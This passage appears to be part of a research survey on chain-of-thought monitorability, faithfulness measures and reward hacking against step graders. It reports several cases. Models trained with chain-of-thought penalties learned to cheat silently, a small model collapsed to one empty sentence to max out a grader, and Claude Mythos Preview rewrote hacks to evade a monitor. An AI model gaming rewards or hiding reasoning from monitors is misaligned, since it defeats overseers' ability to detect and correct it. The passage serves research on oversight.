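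The measure also works for models that generate text in unusual ways. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the three kinds of test to a Google model that generates text in blocks. The model was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its chains were shorter and longer chains are generally easier to monitor. This may be because it still reasons in order from one block to the next.

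OpenAI also tracks controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request, because a model that can do this might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, an OpenAI report from the time of GPT-5.4 Thinking, found that frontier models obeyed instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" in at most 15.4% of their chains. At the time, OpenAI considered model reasoning generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

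Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect more capable models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. They base this on two measures they call imperfect proxies, which are how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, which compared 12 models, the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the instruction the models had to follow and the property the monitor had to predict.

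## Do different measures of faithfulness agree?

Researchers have used edited chains of thought, internal activations and planted hints to measure what they usually call faithfulness. Psychologists who design tests check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same property and whether it differs from measures of other properties. For example, two arithmetic exams should rank pupils in roughly the same order. But if an arithmetic exam ranks pupils exactly as a reading exam does, it may mostly measure how well they read the questions.

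Two faithfulness measures can disagree without either being wrong. A model can use every step it writes and still omit a hint that influenced its answer, so it may score high on causal dependence and low on disclosure. But two measures of disclosure should agree, and neither should just reflect how correct or convincing the reasoning looks.

### Three classifiers on the same chains

In the hint test, a person or program has to read each chain and decide whether it discloses the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the choice of reader matters. He took the 10,276 chains from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models, and applied three classifiers to all of them:

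- a list of 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
- a combined classifier, which uses the same patterns and sends any chain without a match to three language models for a majority vote
- a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer

The classifiers found disclosure in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the chains, respectively. The rates in *Lie to Me* were the judge's. This table compares the judge with the combined classifier:

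| Type of hint | Combined classifier | Judge | Chains only the combined classifier counted | Chains only the judge counted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's or expert's opinion | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Model's earlier answer | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Exploitable grader | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

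Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With opinion hints, the combined classifier and the judge both found disclosure in 1,095 of 2,034 chains and neither did in 54, so they agreed on 56.5%. The combined classifier found disclosure in 97.2% of these chains and the judge in 53.9%. Two unrelated classifiers with those rates would agree on 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461, or about 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

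Kappa couldn't have been much above 0.06 here, because the combined classifier counted almost every chain and the judge counted about half. The low value therefore doesn't mean that their verdicts were unrelated. The combined classifier also counted nearly all the chains that the judge counted, but the judge's standard was stricter. In Young's example, a chain mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and adds "I also arrive at B". The word patterns count this as disclosure because the chain mentions the professor, but the judge doesn't because the chain presents the analysis as the reason.

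On the metadata hints, the judge accepted 297 chains that the combined classifier rejected, so a stricter standard for the judge can't explain that disagreement. For example, one chain described answer D as "most consistent with the expected format", which the judge treated as a reference to the metadata. Young considers both readings defensible, though the judge's seems generous. The combined classifier may also have missed some disclosures, because its language models read at most 4,000 characters of each chain.

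The choice of classifier also changed which models seemed to disclose most often. Switching from the combined classifier to the judge moved Qwen3.5-27B from first (98.9%) to seventh (68.3%) and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two classifiers was 0.67 across the 12 models, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1, the judge found disclosure in 74.8% of chains and the combined classifier in 94.8%. Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025, but they used different prompts, a different version of the model and another classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

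Measuring faithfulness this way again relies on an external grader. This is less of a problem for disclosure than for causal dependence, because any reader can find a mention of the hint in the text. But Young's judge also had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. In the professor example, the model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. A reader who saw only the chain could not check that claim.

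Young recommends that researchers report a range of rates from several classifiers. A range suggests uncertainty about one quantity, but much of the gap between these classifiers arises because they measure two different things. It would be clearer to report separately how often chains mention the hint and how often they credit it with influencing the answer. Young had no human labels, so his comparison can't show which classifier applied its own definition most accurately, though human labels for a few hundred chains could show this.

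### Different tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared tests that earlier researchers had applied to different models and questions. They ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each. These are some results for e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

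| Test | The chain passes if the answer | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a wrong answer | Stays the same, or the chain mentions the suggestion | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the chain short | Changes | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| Replace the chain with filler | Changes | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake | Changes | 58% | 5% | 0% |
| Reword the chain | Stays the same | 47% | 99% | 100% |

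GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, kept the same answer whatever the researchers edited. It therefore passed every test that rewards a stable answer and failed every test that rewards a change, so its perfect scores are not evidence that its explanations were good.

The other models may have a similar problem. If a model changed its answer equally often after any edit, its pass rates for cutting and rewording would add up to 100%. On e-SNLI, they added up to between 89% and 105% for ten of the 11 models. This suggests that the two tests mostly measured how easily an answer changes, regardless of what the edit did to the reasoning. The models were also poor at the task. With a chain of thought, none was right more than 42% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Answers that are nearly guesses may change for no particular reason, so the comparison is stronger evidence of a problem with testing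 weak models than of a problem with the tests themselves. Repeated runs on another task also gave noticeably different scores, because the models wrote new explanations each time.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could give consistent outputs while using one internal process to answer and another to explain. They compare the tests to a police interview, in which a suspect's story may be consistent only because nobody has yet asked the right question. On this view, a failed test is more informative than a passed one.

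Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. To estimate a contribution, they hide different combinations of input words and observe how the probability of the output changes. If a and e are the lists of contributions to the answer and the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity,

CC-SHAP = (a · e)/(‖a‖ ‖e‖).

The score is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions. Suppose Model B from the pen example has the leaked key in its prompt. If the key contributes 90% and the prices 10% to its answer, but the key contributes 10% and the prices 90% to its chain, the score is (0.09 + 0.09)/0.82, or about 0.22. CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them. Its correlation with the test that inserts mistakes was positive for some combinations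 of model and task and negative for others. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, although it is closer to the model's internal workings.

Their argument is a persuasive reason not to call a chain faithful just because it passes one of these tests. It is too strict if the question is only whether an answer depends on a step, because researchers can test that by editing the step, without looking inside the model. But looking inside can give a different estimate of that dependence, as it did when text edits and activation patches disagreed.

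### When an answer forms and which steps matter

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal answer and its written one appear at the same time. After each step, they applied the model's output layer to its activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Their score, belief–CoT agreement (BCA), is the share of steps at which these two indicators match.

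Suppose the probabilities after five steps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the text first gives the answer in step 5. The model counts as committed from step 2, so the indicators match only at steps 1 and 5, and the BCA is 0.4. Across nine open models and seven sets of questions, the average BCA was 0.619. Scores varied mainly with the set of questions. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 0.897 on one set of exam questions and 0.044 on a planning task.

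Both indicators track the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is £12, but the model has internally computed £15 before its first step and writes £15 at the end. Neither indicator registers £12 at any point, so the score is a perfect 1. A chain that mentions the correct option and then rejects it also counts as having given the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues found that 58% of the mismatches they detected were steps at which the estimated probability barely moved. They call these "confabulated steps", though the steps need not contain anything false. They describe most of them as text written after the model had committed to an answer, but their definition also covers steps at which the model has already written the answer and the internal estimate remains low. They estimate that about 85% of these steps came from chains in which the model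 had not committed at least two steps before it wrote the answer.

To test whether such steps matter, the researchers cut 2,088 chains at one of them and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same chain a step or two away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut it at random. They take this as evidence that the model no longer needed the text that followed. However, they had chosen the step of this kind where the correct answer was most probable, which partly explains the higher accuracy. Cutting there also had no advantage over a nearby cut on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the model may still have been working out the answer.

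The researchers also looked at steps where the internal probability jumped while the text showed no new answer. They had expected these steps to contain hidden computation that the model needed, so that cutting there would lower accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with a nearby cut. They now think that a jump may mark when the answer becomes fixed, after which the model can do without the rest. A large internal change therefore didn't identify a step whose removal would do harm. The researchers consider this compatible with their description of BCA as a measure of timing, not of how much a step matters to the answer.

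They also compared BCA with the share of chains in which the model was committed by the halfway point. The correlation across 56 combinations of model and question set was only 0.05. They conclude that the two scores capture different information, which is plausible because a model can commit early and also write its answer early. But a very noisy score would also produce a correlation near zero. To show that BCA captures timing well, researchers would also need a second measure of the same timing that agrees with it.

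In another example of agreement without validity, three judge models read 300 chains, along with summary information from the measurements, and assigned each chain to a type of mismatch. Any two judges agreed on 77% to 82% of the chains, but their majority verdict matched the detectors' label on only 24%. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that steps written after a model has committed to an answer look like ordinary reasoning to a reader. Part of the difference also arises because the judges gave each chain only one label, while the detectors could register several types of mismatch in it.

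### Human labels for single chains

Most of these studies report averages, but someone who relies on a particular answer wants to know whether the chain behind it is faithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the chains while answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The experts first worked separately, then discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their agreement was high, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured after these discussions.

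The labels partly pass the second check, since they don't simply reflect whether the answer was right. The experts called 23% of chains with correct answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. But they couldn't see the models' internal processes and looked instead for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, irrelevant justifications and arguments that favour one option from the start. Many of these are faults of procedural correctness.

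In one example, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. The reasoning chain traces the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful, saying that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the steps seem to follow from one another, and even a real contradiction would not show how the model chose its answer.

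Shen and colleagues then tested 11 detection methods against the labels. Their F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged chains that the experts had called unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged. These are simple averages over the four models and four subjects:

| Method | Evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of the whole chain | Text | 62 |
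| Judge of each step | Text | 55 |
| Insert a mistake | Effect on the answer | 45 |
| Cut the chain short | Effect on the answer | 41 |
| Reword the chain | Effect on the answer | 40 |
| Random guessing | None | 32 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that judge models detect unfaithfulness best. But the best judge's prompt defines unfaithfulness in almost the same terms as the experts' instructions, and the judge reads the same text as the experts, so its score shows how well it can imitate them. Tests that edit the chain of thought produce evidence the experts never had. These tests score lower, which could mean that the tests are poor, that the experts' labels are poor, or that the tests and labels measure different properties.

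The judge's F1 scores were also lower on chains by stronger models, averaging 74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be partly because stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains, as the researchers suggest, but unfaithful labels were also rarer for Gemini, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Random guessing scored 40 on Llama's chains and 23 on Gemini's.

### Models with a known computation

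All these comparisons lack ground truth, an independent record of how the model reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank think a human study of faithfulness is currently impossible because nobody understands how billions of parameters interact to produce one answer. Shen and colleagues also accept that this process can't be observed, and describe the signs in the text as practical substitutes for it.

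Researchers could instead build models whose computation they know. They can translate a short program into the weights of a small Transformer, so that it runs only that program. They could also train two models like those in the pen example, so that one has to use its written steps to calculate the answer and the other learns to copy the answer from a key. If a measure of causal dependence can't distinguish these two models, it isn't worth using on other models.

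Training a model gives less certainty than constructing it directly, because training rewards what the model writes without fixing how the model produces it. The maze models learned from records of a search algorithm, but their paths often didn't depend on those records. Similarly, a model that has learned to copy from a key might still do the sum and use the result when the key is missing. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the key or the steps and see what happens to the answer, but that is the kind of test they had set out to check.

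Built models would also let researchers estimate a measure's error rates. Let s be the share of unfaithful chains that it flags and f the share of faithful chains that it flags by mistake. If it flags a share q of another model's chains, the estimated share that is really unfaithful is

u = (q − f)/(s − f).

With s = 90%, f = 10% and q = 26%, u is 20%. This correction works only if the error rates measured on the small model also hold for the large one. Unlike a small model with one fixed procedure, a large model that reasons in ordinary language may correct an inserted mistake, combine several routes to an answer or depend only slightly on a step. If the large model's false-alarm rate were 20%, with s and q unchanged, only about 9% of its chains would be unfaithful.

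## What happens when a model is trained to raise a grader's score?

A grader's error rate measured on one model's chains of thought may not hold for another model's. Training a model on a grader's score raises the same problem, because the training changes the chains. A grader may be accurate on the model's solutions at the start of training and inaccurate by the end, even though the grader hasn't changed.

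Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain this as a growing gap between a response's true value and the score that stands in for it. The two mostly rise together on ordinary responses, so training on the score improves the model at first. But the grader learned from a limited range of examples, and strong training leads the model to write kinds of text that were rare among them. The score for such text may depend mainly on superficial features that accompanied good work in those examples. A flawed grader may also give a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof, and the fabricated argument is often easier to produce.

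### Why the score keeps rising

A small calculation shows how this can happen with a grader that looks good in tests. Many training methods maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which penalises moving away from it. The optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

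Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are plainly wrong and score 0.20, 39% are correct and score 0.80, and 1% are wrong but polished and score 0.95.

| Optimisation | Average score | Correct | Polished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 39% | 1% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.77 | 88% | 5% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.81 | 89% | 10% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.85 | 66% | 34% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.95 | 2% | 98% |

The score rises in every row, but the share of correct solutions rises and then collapses. The grader's score for each kind of solution stays the same throughout. Its one serious mistake affected 1% of the original solutions, so the mistake would have barely affected the results of a test on those solutions.

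In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues note that larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

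Best-of-N selection can follow the same curve. In the invented example, the highest-scoring of eight solutions is correct 91% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 is correct only 37% of the time, because the 100 will usually include a polished wrong solution. Unlike selection, training changes what the model writes, so it can make a rare kind of text common.

For its April 2026 alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models, Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected, with the aim of making them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates, but never below the level at which Anthropic would have treated the hack as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below that level. The model also saw the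 monitor's reasoning between rounds, so the number of edits may not be the only cause. Anthropic considers the 50-edit version unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

In one of the hacks that the monitor missed without any rewriting, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. This closely resembles the polished wrong solutions in the table.

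### What step graders notice

Before training any model, Tiwari and colleagues measured how changes to a solution or its question affected the scores from two step graders. They had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, where experts had marked the first error, in eight ways. A solution's score is its lowest step score for the Qwen grader and its last step score for the Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of eventual success. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

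| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same:** reword | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Solution no longer fits:** change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
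| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either grader's scores. They fell slightly for wordier text, whereas in *CoLD* longer versions of a step earned higher scores, so a preference for length probably varies between graders. Removing the question also had little effect, much as Xu and colleagues had found with other graders.

One altered solution included an inserted assumption that two numbers, a and b, were both greater than 20. After such insertions, the Qwen grader lowered many solutions' scores by a full point and many others' by almost nothing. If every solution had lost either 1 or 0, an average fall of 0.78 would mean that about a fifth lost nothing. Some of those may have deserved no penalty, since an inserted assumption doesn't necessarily make the later steps wrong if they never use it.

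The paper contradicts itself on the substituted questions. According to its text and a graph, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, most often by about 0.8, while Qwen largely failed to detect it. But the average score fell more for Qwen than for Skywork, whose average fall of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with a typical fall of 0.8. This leaves it unclear which grader is better at detecting that a solution answers a different question, and weakens the paper's claim that the two graders have opposite blind spots.

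Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step graders detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion fits Skywork, which reacts weakly to unfounded assumptions, but it seems too strong for Qwen. Qwen lowers its score by 0.85 when the solution stays the same and only the numbers in the question change, which a grader that responded only to fluent prose would not do.

In a separate test of deliberate attacks, adding short strings of tokens raised a smaller Skywork grader's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. But these attacks had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader and did not raise Qwen's scores.

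### Two training runs

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition problems from AIME 2024. They used the training method that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1, but the reward was a step grader's score and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They recorded accuracy separately.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

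With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the same single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen grader checks for errors, and that sentence contains none. A solution's score is its lowest step score, so each extra step risks lowering it, and the safest solution makes no mathematical claim. The training method also makes it hard for the model to recover, because it reinforces only attempts that score above their group's average. Once every attempt is the same sentence, no attempt scores above the average, and the reward no longer moves the model towards any other answer.

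The same grader was among the strongest on ProcessBench, which contains genuine attempts at problems. A grader can therefore do well on it without having to recognise text that isn't an attempt. Its accuracy on existing solutions is weak evidence of how it will behave as a reward.

### How much of the gain was style?

If a model's score rises while its accuracy stays flat, it might have learned to reason better without yet getting more answers right, or it might have learned a style that the grader favours. To separate these explanations, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions that the Skywork-trained model had written to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They left the mathematics unchanged and scored the solutions again.

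| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or about 43%, of the gain. If the rewording kept the mathematics intact, that part of the gain came from style.

The researchers call the other 57% the "content component", but it can include incorrect reasoning, because rewording a solution preserves its mistakes. A model could also raise its score by attempting more steps, adding a check, or ending with a definite answer, and all of these would survive a rewording. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so most of the content that earned the extra score was presumably wrong.

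The 43% figure is also inexact, because the researchers did not report how much rewording lowers the scores of solutions from before training. If it lowers those too, part of the 0.169 comes from rewording itself and not from what the model learned. In the earlier test, rewording lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which suggests the correction would be small, but that test used larger graders.

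That earlier test also shows how a grader's scores can seem unaffected by style until a model is trained to raise them. Most ways of rewording an ordinary solution may leave its score unchanged, while a few unusual phrasings raise it a lot, and training can find those few. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Skywork grader in the rewording test had 7 billion parameters and the one in training had 1.5 billion, but they give a reason to test graders by training models against them as well as by scoring fixed texts.

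The model's small size limits what the runs show. AIME problems were far too hard for it, so almost none of its attempts were correct. In the invented table, the share of correct solutions rose at first because the model already wrote many of them and the grader scored them higher than plainly wrong ones. When a model writes almost no correct solutions, the grader has few to reward, and the score can rise mainly through the grader's mistakes. A stronger model or easier problems might have produced a real improvement in correctness before any decline. The runs also used only two graders, both small by current standards.

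### Can step scores still be useful?

Graders have a better record at selecting solutions than these runs might suggest. Lightman and colleagues, and more recently Li and colleagues, got better answers by using a step grader to choose among a fixed model's solutions. Because the model was fixed, it could not learn what the grader overlooked.

DeepSeek-AI also distinguished between using a grader to select responses and using it in training. Its report on DeepSeek-R1 lists three difficulties with rewarding steps. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people are too expensive to produce at scale. Third, using a learned step grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining the grader takes extra computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek-AI still thought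 such graders were useful for ranking a model's best responses or guiding a search, but judged that their advantages did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

If a grader becomes unreliable as a model trains against it, the natural remedy is to retrain the grader. When a third of the solutions are polished but wrong, as in the fourth row of the invented table, experts labelling a new sample would quickly find the problem. But the retrained grader will also make mistakes, so developers have to repeat the labelling as the model changes.

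Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the final answer. One simple version is R = wa + (1 − w)s, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the step score, and w is the weight on the answer. With w = 0.5, a correct solution with a step score of 0.7 gets 0.85. The empty sentence gets only 0.5, because it has a step score of 1 without a right answer, so the model does better by solving the problem.

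This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never reaches the right answer, a is always 0, so a wrong attempt with a step score of 0.2 gets 0.1 while the empty sentence still gets 0.5, and the model would probably collapse as before. Multiplying the two parts, R = as, removes the reward for saying nothing, but it also gives every failed attempt zero, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. For a model that succeeds fairly often, the product has an advantage over checking answers alone, because it gives less reward to a right answer that follows from bad steps the grader detects.

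The two graders might also offset each other's errors. The Skywork grader estimates the chance of eventual success, so it should be less likely than the Qwen grader to give full marks to a sentence that makes no progress. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders with different weaknesses, but did not train a model on such a combination.

### Good steps that the model doesn't use

All of these remedies concern bad steps that score well. A more accurate grader would reduce that problem, but it would not help with good steps that play no part in producing the answer. If a single model in training had the habits of both models in the pen example, a step grader would score the two habits equally, and training would strengthen both.

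Training might even favour copying from the leaked key. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic slip in 10% of its attempts when it works the sum out, but only 2% when it already knows that the steps have to end at 12. A perfectly accurate step grader would then give copying a higher average score, so training would produce more post-hoc reasoning with fewer visible mistakes.

Step grading could also discourage a model from disclosing where its answer came from. If Model B wrote "the answer sheet gives 12", the line would be true, but a grader that rewards derivations would give it a low score. Training would then teach the model to write arithmetic instead. This is an argument from how the reward works, and none of Tiwari and colleagues' experiments tests it.

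OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provides direct evidence of a similar effect when the grader penalises signs of misbehaviour. It reports that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought reduced cheating somewhat, but also taught the model to cheat without revealing its intention there.

Penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought can make honest work more rewarding than open cheating while leaving silent cheating as the most rewarding option. Suppose any solution the grader accepts earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and a monitor removes the whole reward if the chain of thought mentions cheating. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, while a successful cheat earns 0 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't.

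Korbak and colleagues base part of their case for monitoring chains of thought on training that grades only a model's outputs. If this training rewards the model for keeping something out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave, its chain of thought may still reveal it. Once the chain also affects the reward, the model may learn to keep it out of the chain too.

### When graders see the chain by accident

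Keeping graders away from chains of thought has proved difficult. In a December 2025 note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, in the risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes.

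The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to grade whole responses. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly. It thinks it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down. It found that the model solved mathematics problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. That test covers only mathematics, and it can't show whether the reasoning text leaves out things that influenced the model.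 Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate account of how the model reasons.

A model can also inherit the effects of grading from earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by previous models, which had themselves learned from transcripts by still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. Even a training run in which no grader sees the model's reasoning may therefore start from a model that has already learned to leave things out.

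Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which describes two other cases. Oversight also had access to chains of thought during the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of the run.

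Redwood Research argues that reading the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes show the problem, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the same check would miss it about 99% of the time. Redwood Research therefore also proposes an automatic test, in which developers change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. This applies the edited-chain test to the grader, whose reward should not depend on the chain of thought at all.

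Redwood Research criticizes these errors but does not think they are the main reason Claude models might write down less of their reasoning. It suspects an indirect effect, in which grading the final output also shapes the chain of thought because a model that doesn't distinguish sharply between the two may carry habits from one to the other. If that is right, hiding the chain of thought from graders would not fully protect it, and it is harder to attribute any later change in a model's reasoning to a particular accident.

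Developers have a practical reason to care about such changes. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The accompanying guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These guidelines are recommendations, not evidence that any particular run complied.

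### Alternatives to penalising the chain

Developers who detect cheating during training have an alternative to penalizing it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. This prevented reward hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. An ordinary penalty tends to leave undetected hacks in place and can make them more common. So far, the researchers have demonstrated their method only with small models and simple monitors.

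Developers can also reward a chain for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards the mutual information between a model's chain and its output. For chains C and outputs Y written in response to a question q, this is

I(C; Y | q) = H(Y | q) − H(Y | C, q),

where H measures uncertainty. If a model answers £12 half the time and £18 the other half, a reader who knows only the question has one bit of uncertainty. A chain that settles which answer will follow removes the whole bit, and one that fits both answers equally well removes nothing. This reward requires neither labels nor a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to evade.

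Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models with undamaged chains, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chains more relevant to the final answer.

These results are evidence that training on chains of thought doesn't always make them less useful for oversight. But mutual information measures how well a chain predicts the answer, regardless of why it does, so Model B's chain could get as high a reward as Model A's.

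## Does rewarding only correct answers make models use their reasoning?

Developers can reward only the final answer so that a model doesn't learn a step grader's weaknesses. This outcome-only training doesn't directly reward the model for polishing its chain of thought for a reader, but it doesn't require the model to use the chain either. In the pen example, an answer checker gives Model A and Model B the same reward for answering £12.

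Training that rewards only correct answers can indirectly encourage a model to use its chain of thought. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time without working through the problem in writing and 80% of the time when it does, attempts that work through the problem are rewarded more often, and training makes them more common. If the model is right 80% of the time either way, the reward doesn't favour written working. The effect should therefore depend on whether the model needs written steps for the task. Yu and colleagues examined this with two new scores, one for how much the answer depends on the chain and one for whether a reader could get the answer from the chain alone.

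### Two scores for a chain

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a variant of the truncation test. The researchers cut a chain of T tokens after each token k and make the model answer. They record p_k, the probability of the answer that the model gave in the end, and compare it with p_T, the probability of the same answer after the full chain:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other answer". JS is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. If the probability of "this answer" moves from 0.5 to 1.0, the midpoint is 0.75, the two divergences are about 0.21 and 0.42 bits, and JS is about 0.31 bits. A move from 0 to 1 gives the maximum of 1 bit.

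Suppose a model gives the answer £12 a probability of 0.5 when its chain is cut anywhere in the first 60%, and 1.0 when it is cut later. Its CIR is 0.6 × 0.31, or about 0.19. If the probability had started at 0 instead of 0.5, the CIR would be 0.6. The score therefore depends on how well the model can guess without the chain and, like Lanham and colleagues' truncation score, on how late in the chain the answer becomes clear.

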